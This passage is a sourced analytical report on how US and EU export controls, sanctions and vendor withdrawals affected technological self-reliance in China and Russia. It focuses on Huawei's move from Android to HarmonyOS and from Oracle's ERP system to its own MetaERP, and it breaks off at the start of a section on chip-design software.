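# Did Digital Service Cutoffs Speed Up Technological Self-Reliance in China and Russia?

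## What a digital cutoff is and what counts as self-reliance

A digital cutoff occurs when a law or a company's decision ends a user's access to software, updates, cloud services, chip manufacturing or AI models that the user had relied on. Since 2019 the US government, the European Union and many Western companies have imposed such cutoffs on users in China and Russia. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, lost Google's app store and later its main chip manufacturer. Russian companies could no longer buy new Microsoft products, and Chinese-owned firms abroad lost access to some American AI models.

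A cutoff is meant to take a capability away from its target, but it also gives the target a reason to build its own, and often a home market free of foreign competitors in which to sell it. Analysts disagree about which effect is larger. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that controls on chip exports set China back only briefly and provoked an all-out effort to do without foreign technology. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, was much less sure that such an effort would succeed, because the controls on Huawei restricted chip-design software and chipmaking equipment, where Chinese firms were weakest. Both could be right, since a country can lose years of capability and still end up with an industry it would not otherwise have had.

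### Three ways access ends

Most of the Chinese cases begin with export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The main American instrument for targeting particular organisations is the Entity List, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to the overview in BIS's *Entity List*, the bureau first issued it in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Under BIS's current regulation, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to list. The regulation requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to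 believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has taken part in such activity or poses a significant risk of doing so.

Listing formally imposes a licence requirement, not a ban. Each entry specifies which items need a licence. For some organisations, that means every item subject to US export rules, including goods that unlisted buyers in the same country can buy without a licence. In practice, BIS usually presumes it will refuse an application. The list covers only the organisations it names. A September 2025 rule would have extended it to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

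When the US government listed Huawei in May 2019, the rules covered American-made hardware but left a large gap. Fuller explains that a company such as Qualcomm could design a chip entirely in the United States, have it manufactured by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC (a foundry makes chips for other companies), and sell it to Huawei without permission. The government closed the gap in August 2020 by revising the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad.

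BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022) sets out two conditions that must both be met for the revised rule to apply. First, the product must be made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was. Second, the seller must know that a specially marked organisation on the Entity List is a party to the deal, or that the product will go into something such an organisation makes or orders. The Qualcomm type of chip now meets the first condition in both ways, because it is designed with American technology and manufactured with American machines. The rule applies regardless of the seller's nationality. It reached so far because American firms held 52 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2018, by Fuller's figures, and were the only suppliers of some types.

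BIS has reused this kind of rule several times. Less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, it announced versions covering all of Russia and Belarus, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The newest extension covers remote access, meaning the use of computing power over a network without possessing the chips. Since 19 November 2026, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in certain countries. These countries include China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

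Sanctions, by contrast, restrict what a country's own citizens and companies may do for people in the target country. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers them, has forbidden Americans anywhere in the world to supply certain services to anyone in Russia. OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) lists IT consultancy and design, as well as support and cloud services for business management software and for engineers' design and manufacturing software. OFAC issued the order on 12 June 2024 and it took effect on 12 September, which gave customers three months to prepare. Russian subsidiaries of American owners are exempt. The EU followed in October 2025 with a ban on certain AI services, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025). The Sofia Globe's *EU adopts 19th package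 of sanctions on Russia* (2025) also lists high-performance computing among the restricted services.

Companies also leave by choice, sometimes well before the law requires it. Microsoft announced in March 2022 that it would suspend all new sales in Russia, more than two years before the OFAC order. The motives are hard to separate. DFRLab's *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism*, a study from the Atlantic Council's digital research group, lists compliance with sanctions, fear for employees, support for Ukraine, a wish to show resolve to Western governments, and restrictions by Russia itself. AI developers have also chosen to restrict access through their terms of service. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from excluded regions, including China, kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported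 that the company's new terms exclude any firm more than 50 percent owned by entities from those regions, wherever it operates.

### What stops at once and what lasts

A cloud account or a hosted AI model runs on the supplier's computers, so the user loses it when the supplier closes the account. Installed software keeps running after a halt to new sales, but without updates it accumulates security holes and gradually stops working with newer hardware and file formats. Much professional software falls between these two cases because customers rent it for a fixed term. Fuller points out that Huawei could legally keep using American chip-design programs after its listing, but only until its current licences expired.

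Physical goods remain usable after a cutoff. Huawei placed extra orders with TSMC before the revised rule took full effect in September 2020, and Fuller estimated that its stock of some chips might last eighteen months. Finished designs also remain usable. If TSMC had been free to keep manufacturing the chips Huawei had already designed, Huawei would have needed no new designs for about two years. Chipmaking machines can run for a long time, but they need parts and maintenance, and BIS judges later applications for spare parts by the policy in force at that time. Open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, also remain usable because their developers cannot recall the copies, though they can decline to release the next version.

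This makes early assessments unreliable. A company that looks unharmed a year after a cutoff may still be relying on inventory and unexpired licences, and suffer the loss later.

### How a target can respond

Targets have five responses open to them, and most combine several:

- stockpiling, or buying ahead of an expected cutoff;
- domestic substitution, which Russian policy calls import substitution: replacing the foreign product with one made at home;
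- turning to suppliers in third countries;
- evasion of the cutoff;
- doing without.

A country that replaces a lost service with one from a third country still depends on a foreign supplier. DFRLab concludes that Russia, having lost much Western technology, is becoming more digitally dependent on China. For the most advanced products, there may be no third country to turn to. People in the American chip industry told Fuller they had estimated that equipping a leading-edge factory outside the reach of US controls would take four to six years, and even that plan relied mostly on machines that American companies would build overseas.

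Cutoffs are easier to evade for some products than for others. Chips are small and sell by the million, whereas a chipmaking machine is heavy and needs specialists to install and maintain it. CSIS cites reports that Huawei used shell companies to get 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI processors, from TSMC. It also describes a case in which Singapore charged three men with using false pretences to buy $390 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The servers then went to Malaysia. Individuals have simpler methods. RTÉ reported that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through a VPN, which disguises their location.

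Doing without the lost technology leaves the least evidence of any response to a cutoff. A firm might cancel a product, keep an old machine running, or have clerks do by hand what a program used to do, and none of this appears in sales figures.

The responses also interfere with each other. Fuller thought in 2021 that Huawei's most promising course was to find indirect ways of using the American design software it already knew, rather than develop alternatives. Engineers who can still use foreign tools don't become customers for domestic ones, so a cutoff that firms can evade does less damage but also puts less pressure on them to build substitutes. Fuller also argued that controls on a single company would give the rest of Chinese industry little reason to help build substitutes, while controls on a wide range of firms would drive them, and some foreign suppliers, to cooperate. He expected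 the Biden administration to maintain or loosen the controls, but in October 2022 it extended them to whole classes of chips and equipment for China. That is much closer to the situation in which he had predicted serious substitution.

### Why market share is not enough

Self-reliance is the ability to keep performing a function if foreign suppliers withdraw. Governments and journalists often measure it by domestic suppliers' market share, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

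The simplest way for the domestic share to rise is for foreign competitors to leave. Suppose foreign vendors sell 70 licences a year in a market and domestic vendors sell 30. If the foreign vendors leave, the domestic share of new sales rises from 30 to 100 percent, even though domestic vendors sell no more licences than before.

Requiring organisations to buy domestic products has a similar effect. Russia passed a law in 2015 that created a register of domestic software for state organisations to buy from. In May 2019 the government required telecommunications companies to use domestic equipment to store the records they must keep, although, according to DFRLab, many of the domestic products at the time could not do what the companies needed. Purchases made under such rules show how strictly officials enforce the rules, but they are weak evidence that the buyers would otherwise have chosen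 the products.

A product can count as domestic and still depend on foreign parts. The criteria for the Russian register, as DFRLab gives them, concern who owns the product and where the revenue goes, so a program can meet them while running on foreign components. Counting parts helps only a little. CSIS cites as evidence of progress that Huawei's Pura 70 phones contain 33 components from China and 5 from elsewhere. If one of the five is essential and has no Chinese equivalent, the phone still depends on a foreign supplier. The count also leaves out any foreign machines and software used to make the other 33.

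Four tests together give a fairer picture, and each of the cases that follow goes through them:

1. Domestic share: how much of the market, in installed systems as well as new sales, has moved to domestic products?
2. Quality against the lost product: does the replacement do the same work as reliably and at a similar cost? Matching the specification may not be enough. One estimate that Fuller cites is that Chinese chipmaking equipment would have to promise at least a 10 percent better yield, meaning more working chips per batch, before factories would leave suppliers they trusted.
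3. Remaining foreign inputs: which parts, machines and programs still come from abroad, and could the maker carry on without them? In early 2021 analysts did not expect a factory with only Chinese equipment before 2026, and then only for 90-nanometre chips, when the best factories were already mass-producing at 5 nanometres.
4. Sales where customers have a free choice: do people buy the product in export markets, or at home when a foreign rival is on offer? Fuller suspected that Huawei's network equipment, if it had to use older chips, might find few buyers outside Chinese government procurement.

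### Acceleration, capability loss and the counterfactual

In a hypothetical case, a country depends on a foreign design program and plans to have a domestic replacement in year 10. The foreign supplier withdraws in year 0. The project then gets more money and engineers, and the replacement arrives in year 6, but it performs only 70 percent as well as the foreign program.

Acceleration is domestic substitution that happens earlier or goes further than it would have without the cutoff, in this case four years earlier. Capability loss is anything the target could do before and can no longer do, or does later, worse or at higher cost. In this case, users have nothing for six years and then a product that is 30 percent worse. If a year of full performance counts as 100 points, they would have had 1,000 points over the decade with the foreign program and get 280 without it (four years at 70). A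 two-year stock of unexpired licences would raise that to 480. The cutoff caused both acceleration and capability loss, so reporting only one can make it look like a clear failure or a clear success.

The four-year acceleration depends entirely on when the project would have finished without the cutoff. If it would have slipped to year 14, the acceleration is eight years. If it would have finished in year 6 anyway, there is no acceleration, and users suffered the loss for nothing. Official plans are a poor guide to this date. Russia founded a state nanotechnology company, Rusnano, in 2007. According to DFRLab, it missed its 2011 targets and never met the later ones for mass production. The foreign product also keeps improving. If it improves by half by year 6, the domestic replacement performs only about 47 percent as well as what competitors abroad are using.

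It is particularly hard to establish what would have happened in China and Russia without the cutoffs, because both governments already wanted to replace foreign technology. China's State Council issued circulars to promote the chip industry in 2001 and 2011, the government adopted a plan for "indigenous innovation" in 2006, and a national chip programme with its own investment fund followed in 2014, a year before the industrial plan Made in China 2025. Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament in December 2014 that the country must reduce its "critical dependence on foreign technology". Some of what appeared after 2019 or 2022 was therefore already under way. Companies as large as Alibaba and Baidu might also have built their own AI models if ChatGPT had been available in China, although RTÉ writes that its absence spurred them to do so. In Russia, even the earlier period is not a clean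 baseline, because Putin's push was partly a response to the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014.

A change of direction right after a cutoff is better evidence of its effect than growth that a government had already planned. Fuller found such a change in China. American tariffs on Chinese chips in June 2018 did not prompt a new push for independence, and neither did the export controls that nearly ruined Huawei's smaller rival ZTE that spring. The shift came after Huawei's listing in May 2019. The national chip fund had put just 4.2 percent of its first round of money into equipment and materials. For its second round, in July 2019, the fund planned to spend far more on equipment, and it made a much larger investment in design software. The sequence suggests that the listing changed where the money went, although two months is a short time to plan a national fund, and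 a bigger budget does not mean that China could build working equipment.

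## How Huawei replaced Google's software on its phones

When the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company's phones ran Google's Android operating system. Google immediately stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei models. In China, Huawei now sells phones that run its own system, HarmonyOS, whose latest versions contain no Android code. Outside China, its phones still run a version of Android, and far fewer people buy them than in 2019.

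### Preparations from 2012

Huawei had years of warning. In 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee investigated the ties of Huawei and its rival ZTE to the Chinese government, and the opportunities for espionage those ties might create. Investigators interviewed officials at both companies' headquarters in China, and executives testified at an open hearing that September, according to the committee's *Chairman Rogers and Ranking Member Ruppersberger Warn American Companies*. ITIF's *Backfire*, a study from a Washington technology policy think tank, dates the start of Huawei's preparations for restrictions to the committee's report.

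ITIF's findings on the operating system roughly fit that date. In 2014 Huawei looked into using Microsoft's Windows Phone or Samsung's Tizen instead of Android. In May 2015 it applied for a patent on a way of sharing tasks among devices, so at least some of the research must have happened in 2014 or earlier. Also in 2015, it released LiteOS, a small system for connected devices such as sensors, parts of which it later used in HarmonyOS.

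A system for sensors is a long way from one for phones, though, and fear of sanctions wasn't the only reason to work on it. Huawei said in its 2019 launch statement, which Deccan Chronicle published as *Huawei launches HarmonyOS, a new Operating System*, that it had begun exploring a single system for many kinds of device about ten years earlier, which was before the House report.

The company's preparations also went beyond operating systems. Its stocks of raw materials, which include electronic components, grew by more than 86 percent from 2017 to 2018. Its research spending more than tripled in real terms between 2013 and 2020, faster than at any comparable company. ITIF acknowledges that Huawei may have spent this money to expand abroad rather than to protect itself. The jump in stocks is harder to explain that way, because it came in a single year, just as US pressure was growing.

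### What Google withdrew

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the list. It cited an indictment that accused the company of supplying American goods, technology and services to Iran without a licence. From 16 May, suppliers needed a licence to provide the listed companies with anything subject to US export rules.

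The listing left Huawei with Android's basic system but cut it off from the programs Google adds to it. Google publishes the system's code for anyone to use, so Huawei could keep building phones on it, as Fortune (2019) pointed out. It could also still get security fixes through the open-source project, though more slowly than manufacturers that receive them directly from Google. Google supplies its own programs under contract. They include the Play Store, Gmail, Maps, YouTube and background services that many other companies' apps use for notifications, payments or location. A new Huawei phone sold in Europe could still make calls and run apps, but it came without the Play Store, where most people got their apps, and some apps from other sources didn't work properly.

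Losing Google's services hardly mattered in China. The government already blocked them there, so Huawei had always sold its Chinese phones with only the open-source part of Android. Engadget's *Google suspends Huawei's Android support (updated)* (2019) predicted that Huawei's Chinese business would suffer little but that its expensive models would struggle abroad.

Google explained in February 2020 that US law let it work with Huawei only on phone models already on sale by 16 May 2019, according to PhoneArena's *Google finally opens up about having its apps banned*. ITIF dates the software cutoff, in practice, to August 2020, when the last of a series of temporary licences ran out, but that is more than a year too late for new phones. The licences helped people who owned older models. They permitted bug fixes and security patches but no updates that added functions, according to the law firm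 Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates* (2019). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended them for the last time until 13 August 2020. Engadget expected that after that date, owners of phones such as the P30 Pro would probably not get the next version of Android.

### From Android code to a separate system

Huawei announced HarmonyOS on 9 August 2019, twelve weeks after the listing, but still had no replacement for Android on phones. According to Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Self-Developed, Sanctions-Proof Operating System* (2019), version 1.0 was for televisions. Huawei planned a second version in 2020 for products such as computers, watches and car displays, and did not name phones among them.

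Harmony OS 2.0 reached phones first as a test release, and developers soon found Android inside it. XDA Developers' *Huawei's initial Harmony OS 2.0 beta appears to be based on Android* describes how one developer installed a simple app written for a very old version of Android and got Android's usual warning about outdated apps, with "Harmony OS" in place of "Android". Another used Android's standard debugging tool to copy most of the system's files and found among them the Android framework, the ready-made functions that Android apps call to show a button, open the camera or send a notification.

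Huawei had said earlier that it would use Android code as a transitional step. Doing so kept existing Android apps working, so customers could move to HarmonyOS without losing them, and developers didn't have to adapt them.

In October 2024 Huawei removed the Android code from its operating system with the release of HarmonyOS NEXT, later renamed HarmonyOS 5. The new system has its own programming language and its own kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). It also uses no code from Linux, the open-source kernel on which Android is built. Android apps can't start on the new system because it lacks the Android functions they call, so developers have to write new versions that call Huawei's functions instead.

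HarmonyOS Next does not run Android apps natively, but its users can still use some of them. Android Authority's *People are already running Android apps on Harmony OS Next* reported that testers had found a tool named "Easy Abroad", apparently meant for Chinese tourists, that opens Android apps inside a container, which supplies the Android environment the system lacks.

### Recruiting developers

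A new phone system needs apps to attract buyers, but few developers will write apps for a system without users. Huawei concentrated on the 5,000 apps that accounted for more than 99 percent of the time people spent on their phones. It had 200 native apps in January 2024 and more than 4,000 by early April, according to Yicai Global's *HarmonyOS App Ecosystem Is Huawei's Key Focus for 2024, Rotating Chairman Says* (2024). Huawei also spent 6 billion yuan a year on development support, according to PPC Land's *Huawei launches HarmonyOS NEXT, a complete break from Android ecosystem in 2024*. Shenzhen Government Online described a further plan by the city, where Huawei has its headquarters, to provide training, workspace and finance. Chinese developers also knew that Huawei already sold about one in six phones in the country and could move those customers to the new system.

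It is unclear how many native apps now exist. In November 2026 Huawei counted more than 460,000 apps and services, but many of these are not fully adapted. Sacks (2026), in *Huawei Is Betting on the Future with HarmonyOS*, put the number of apps at about 30,000 in March. Later in the year Shenzhen Government Online reported that more than 23,000 of over 400,000 apps and services had completed native adaptation. In August Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claimed more than 100,000 native apps, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices* (2026). The counts probably differ because there is no shared definition of a native app. Even the lowest is more than four times Huawei's target of 5,000, so Chinese users are unlikely to find many apps missing.

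Sacks notes that people in Europe or the Middle East won't want a phone that can't run WhatsApp. Huawei has signed up the ride-hailing company Grab and the airline Emirates, but it needs many more such partners before it can sell the system widely abroad.

### How many people use HarmonyOS

On 24 November 2026 Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running the Android-free versions of HarmonyOS. The number was 36 million at the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026). Qimiao Toolbox, an outside tracker, had estimated 100 million eight days before Huawei's announcement, according to TechNode's *Huawei's native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026). The tracker uses data from Huawei's app store, so its estimate is only partly independent.

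A much larger figure, one billion devices, appears in many accounts. ITIF uses it, at one point as "nearly a billion users", to argue that HarmonyOS directly threatens Android and Windows. But Yicai Global's *Huawei Releases HarmonyOS Next, Its First Android-Free OS* reports that a Huawei executive announced the figure at the Android-free system's launch in October 2024, so nearly all of those devices must have been running earlier versions. Many weren't phones either. ABI Research's *HarmonyOS* lists watches, televisions and home appliances among the products that use the system, so a household with a Huawei phone, watch and television could count three times.

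The best figures on phone sales come from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. HarmonyOS phones made up 24 percent of sales in China in the second quarter of 2026 and 22 percent in the third. Their worldwide share was 5 percent in both quarters. Chinese buyers were free to choose other systems, since Android phones made up 60 percent of the market in the third quarter and iPhones 18 percent.

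They were choosing a phone, however, not just an operating system. The share was already 17 percent in the third quarter of 2024, before the Android-free version came out, and it follows Huawei's phone sales. Some of the growth in 2026 also came from a worldwide shortage of memory chips. According to Counterpoint, Huawei bought more of its components from local manufacturers, which protected it from price rises that hurt its competitors.

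Huawei does not sell HarmonyOS phones outside China. Its phones abroad still come with EMUI, a system based on Android, according to Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026). The 5 percent of world sales therefore consists entirely of phones sold in China. Where customers expect international apps, Huawei still relies on Google's open-source code.

### Separating the loss of Google from the loss of chips

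Huawei shipped 20 percent of the world's smartphones in 2019. According to ITIF, its share then fell to "virtually zero", and it had recovered to only 4 percent by December 2024. The effects of losing Google's software and losing advanced chips can be roughly separated, although press reports usually blame the two together. The losses came more than a year apart, and only the loss of chips affected sales in China.

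Between May 2019 and August 2020, new Huawei phones lacked Google's apps, but the company could still get advanced chips from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. In the first year after the listing, Huawei's revenue fell by 14 percent outside China and rose by 12 percent inside it. Its share of Chinese phone sales rose from 37 percent in 2019 to 38 percent in 2020. HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designs its chips, reached its highest share of the world market for smartphone chips, 16 percent, in the second quarter of 2020. These figures are consistent with the loss of Google hurting Huawei abroad but not at home. The 14 percent fall also reflects the pandemic and includes network equipment, which several governments were excluding at the time, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing Google alone.

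On 17 August 2020 the US government closed the gap in the chip rules. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) announced this together with the end of the temporary licences, which may be one reason people confuse the two losses. Huawei's share of Chinese phone sales dropped to about 5 percent in 2021. The loss of Google's services can't explain that drop, because Chinese customers had never had them. HiSilicon's share of the smartphone chip market reached zero in the second quarter of 2022. Huawei's total revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. It had been a record 891 billion yuan in 2020, according to Deccan Herald's *China's Huawei Technologies posts 2.2% growth in annual revenue*, and was 636.8 billion in 2021, according to Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*.

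Part of that fall came from Huawei's 2020 sale of its budget phone brand, Honor, to a group of private and state-backed investors for 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. As a separate company, Honor could buy foreign chips again, so the business survived, but its sales no longer counted as Huawei's. ITIF finds that the two companies together held an average of 29 percent of the Chinese market from 2022 to 2024, compared with 38 percent in 2020.

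The recovery also depended on chips. Huawei had already put HarmonyOS on its phones when its share of the Chinese phone market was at its lowest. Sales picked up after 2023, when it began using a 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. Huawei probably shipped more than 45 million phones in 2024, according to Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak*, but the number of working chips per batch still limited production.

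After 2020, the loss of Google's services and a shortage of chips both hurt Huawei's phone sales outside China, and nobody can say precisely how much damage each did. In New Zealand, Huawei's share of phone sales fell from almost a quarter at its peak to about one in 20 in early 2021. The technology writer Bill Bennett, who reported those figures, blames the loss of Google's services, but by then Huawei was also short of chips.

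### ITIF's argument that the measures backfired

ITIF argues that the American measures made Huawei more innovative and harmed its former American suppliers. It estimates that these suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024, assuming that Huawei spent about 15 percent of its operating costs on American products and would otherwise have kept spending about a third. Such losses are a cost to the United States, but they don't show that Huawei gained.

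The evidence of gains comes mostly from Huawei's research spending and staffing. The company spent an average of 20 percent of its revenue on research from 2019 to 2023, more than any competitor except Intel. Researchers made up 45 percent of its staff in the five years before the listing and 55 percent from 2020 to 2024. Yet ITIF also reports that research spending grew more slowly after the restrictions than before them. Research can take up a larger share of revenue simply because revenue has fallen. If revenue drops 29 percent and research spending stays the same, that share becomes 40 percent larger. Some of the increase does reflect higher spending, which reached a record 192.3 billion yuan in 2025. How much of it went into HarmonyOS is unknown, because Huawei was also designing chips and replacing Oracle's business software in those years.

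Huawei also had state support that few companies could count on. ITIF estimates it at $75 billion from the company's founding to 2019, mostly in credit and tax breaks. After the listing, the central and Shenzhen governments gave Huawei more than 215 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, to buy two chip plants and build at least three more. The state-owned operator China Mobile awarded Huawei 60 percent of its 5G base station contracts in 2021. Chinese taxpayers therefore bore some of the cost of adapting to the cutoff, and that share does not appear in Huawei's accounts.

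Huawei's position before and after the measures looks like this:

| Measure | Before | Low point | Latest | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world phone sales | 20% (2019) | almost zero | 5% (Q3 2026, HarmonyOS only) | ITIF, Counterpoint Research |
| Share of Chinese phone sales | 38% (2020, with Honor) | about 5% (2021) | 22% (Q3 2026) | ITIF, Counterpoint Research |
| Share of smartphone chips | 16% (Q2 2020) | zero (Q2 2022) | 4% (Q1 2025) | ITIF |
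| Total revenue, billion yuan | 891 (2020) | 637 (2021) | 881 (2025) | Deccan Herald, Huawei |
| Share of radio network equipment | 30% (2016) | not given | at least 31% (2025) | ITIF |

Only network equipment is above its earlier level, and that business never depended on Google's apps.

ITIF also understates Huawei's losses abroad. It writes that between 2019 and 2024 Huawei's revenue rose by 4 percent in China and fell by 7 percent elsewhere, and that China's share of the total went from 59 to 71 percent. Changes that small could not have raised the share that much, but the figures fit if 4 and 7 percent are yearly rates. With total 2019 revenue set at 100, revenue from China would have grown from 59 to about 72 by 2024 and the rest would have shrunk from 41 to about 29, which puts China's share at just over 71 percent. On that reading, Huawei lost around 30 percent of its revenue outside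 China in five years. Some of this business is now coming back. In 2025 revenue grew by 8.8 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and by 15.7 percent in the rest of Asia, against 0.2 percent in China, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*.

Huawei's leaders have encouraged the view that the measures backfired. In 2026 Eric Xu thanked the United States "for enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", according to TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*. He was talking about chips, not phone software, and he admitted that Huawei's chips were still some years behind. He also has an interest in persuading Washington that its controls don't work.

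### Whether Huawei would have built it anyway

Two months before the listing, a Huawei spokesperson said that the company had backup systems "but only for use in extenuating circumstances". Its continued use of Windows on laptops suggests that this was true. Microsoft had a licence to supply Windows for them until March 2025, and reports that Huawei was launching new laptops solely with HarmonyOS appeared only after the licence expired. If Huawei kept Windows for as long as it could, it would probably have kept Google's version of Android on its phones too. The cutoff therefore very likely sped up Huawei's switch to its own phone software, although nobody can say by how many years, because no earlier plan for a phone version of HarmonyOS is known.

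The break with Android in 2024 is harder to attribute to the cutoff. Android's open-source code was still free to use, and Huawei's phones that used it were selling well in China. The company may have feared that the US government would later restrict the code too, but it also had a commercial reason to want its own platform. Xu described the platform in 2024 as "a third mobile operating system for the world", according to PC Tech Magazine's *We Call on Developers to Build Native Apps For HarmonyOS*. The Chinese government also wanted a domestic platform, and in December 2019 it had told its agencies to phase out foreign hardware and software by 2022.

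According to ITIF, Huawei had been working on alternatives since 2012, so it would have finished some of them even without the 2019 measures. This weakens ITIF's claim that those measures drove Huawei's innovation. It also suggests that the threat of a cutoff can start domestic substitution years before any government imposes one. Huawei responded to the threat by developing LiteOS and stockpiling components, but it put its own system on phones only after it had lost Google's.

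## Business and chip-design software at Huawei and other Chinese firms

Huawei's listing in May 2019 also cut it off from the Oracle system that ran its accounts and supply chain, and from the American programs its engineers used to design chips. In 2023 Huawei announced replacements for both. By Huawei's own account, the new business system does most of what the old one did. The new chip-design tools cover only older generations of chips. Chinese firms that can still buy American tools have bought more of them since a short halt to sales in 2025.

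### What Huawei lost when Oracle withdrew support

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software keeps a company's accounts, purchasing, stock and production in one set of records. If a customer orders 100 routers and 60 are in stock, the system schedules production of the other 40, orders the parts, and later issues the invoice and enters the sale in the accounts. Without it, each department would have to pass these figures to the next by hand.

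Tao, the Huawei board member who led the replacement project, writes in *The challenges of building Huawei's next-generation MetaERP* that the company had used such business software for more than twenty years. By 2019 its system supported operations in more than 170 countries. It processed 760,000 lines of sales orders and 15 million accounting entries a day.

Within days of the listing, Huawei's ERP vendors told it that they would suspend supplies and services. The installed software kept running, so Huawei could still take orders and pay suppliers. It lost hardware supplies, upgrades and technical support, according to ERP Today's *Huawei talks making the “TikTok of ERP”, MetaERP*, which is based on an interview with the company. Huawei's staff would have to fix serious faults, find and close security holes, and adapt the system to changes in countries' tax rules without the vendors' help.

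These risks grew each year, but none stopped the business immediately. Huawei could therefore keep using a complete, working product while it built the replacement, which it could not do when Google withdrew from Huawei's new phones.

### How Huawei built and tested MetaERP

Huawei announced in April 2023 that the replacement, MetaERP, had taken about three years and several thousand people. If "several thousand" means 3,000 people working full time, that is about 9,000 person-years. Huawei also had help from Kingdee and Yonyou, two Chinese companies that already sold ERP software.

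Over two decades, Huawei had connected many other programs to the old system and added its own custom code. Tao compares the result to a run-down building with pipes crossing in all directions. The engineers first removed more than 1,000 connections and 3.2 million lines of custom code so that MetaERP would not have to reproduce them.

Huawei next had to change systems without stopping the company. It built a tool that moved connected programs from the old system to MetaERP while they kept working. Another tool copied and checked 320 billion lines of data in 35 hours, fast enough to do the work at weekends, when it would disrupt the business least.

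Deng, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, noted at the time that MetaERP runs on Huawei's own operating system and database. Oracle is also a major database supplier, so a Chinese ERP program running on an Oracle database would still depend on Oracle. Huawei's database can handle up to 30 million accounting entries a day, twice the load Tao gives for the old system.

Huawei tested MetaERP by using it to close its monthly, quarterly and annual accounts. In a closing, accountants add up the period's transactions and check that the totals agree, which is likely to reveal lost or duplicated records. Huawei reported no faults, delays or accounting adjustments in any of the closings. The company is the only source for that result, although large errors in the annual accounts would have been hard to hide from its auditors.

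Huawei also reported that in April 2023 MetaERP handled 100 percent of the company's "business scenarios" and 80 percent of its business volume. The system could process every type of transaction, but a fifth of the volume was still handled outside it. This is hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement that it had already replaced the old system.

Tao writes that MetaERP processes accounting entries immediately, while the old system had a 30-minute delay. Part of that improvement probably comes from replacing a 20-year-old system with a new one. It would be fairer to compare MetaERP with the software Oracle sells today, which Huawei could have bought if the US government had not put Huawei on its Entity List.

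Huawei told ERP Today that without the sanctions it would never have considered developing its own ERP system. That is easy to believe, since Huawei had stayed with the same supplier for two decades. But other Chinese firms had left Oracle without being forced to. Alibaba, for example, began removing products made by Oracle, IBM and the storage company EMC as early as 2014. Huawei might eventually have done the same, but nothing suggests it would have done so by 2023. MetaERP is therefore one of the clearest cases of sanctions speeding up self-reliance, though building it took thousands of people several years that they could have spent on products to sell.

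### Customers outside Huawei

MetaERP's success inside Huawei does not show whether other companies would choose it. In 2023 Huawei said that the system was "only meant for Huawei internal usage". Two outside specialists who spoke to ERP Today doubted that it could become much more than that. Steven Ingram of the consultancy Deloitte thought that the sanctions on Huawei would put customers off, particularly because they cannot easily see what an ERP program does with their data. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research said that a software company has to keep adding what its customers ask for, and that a team that has worked for a single employer has no practice at that.

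Two years later, several state-owned enterprises, reportedly in energy and similar sectors, had adopted MetaERP, according to China Daily's *Huawei's ERP system gains traction with SOEs, rivaling Oracle and SAP* (2025). China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, relied on unnamed sources and identified none of the customers, so readers cannot check whether they use the system throughout the company or in only a few offices. State-owned firms are also under political pressure to buy Chinese software, so a company with a free choice might still prefer Oracle or its German rival SAP.

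SAP and Oracle together accounted for more than half of ERP sales to larger Chinese companies in 2023, while Yonyou led among small and medium-sized firms with 30 percent, according to figures from the research firm Tenba Group cited by ERP Today. If Huawei's product is good enough for big state companies, it could take sales from SAP and Oracle in the part of the market where they were still ahead.

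### Where chip designers still need the vendor

EDA software (electronic design automation) is the set of programs with which engineers design and check chips. Three companies lead the field: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the EDA division of the German group Siemens, which is based largely in the United States. For a digital chip, such as a phone processor, the work goes roughly like this:

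1. Engineers write code that describes what the chip should do, and simulate it to find mistakes.
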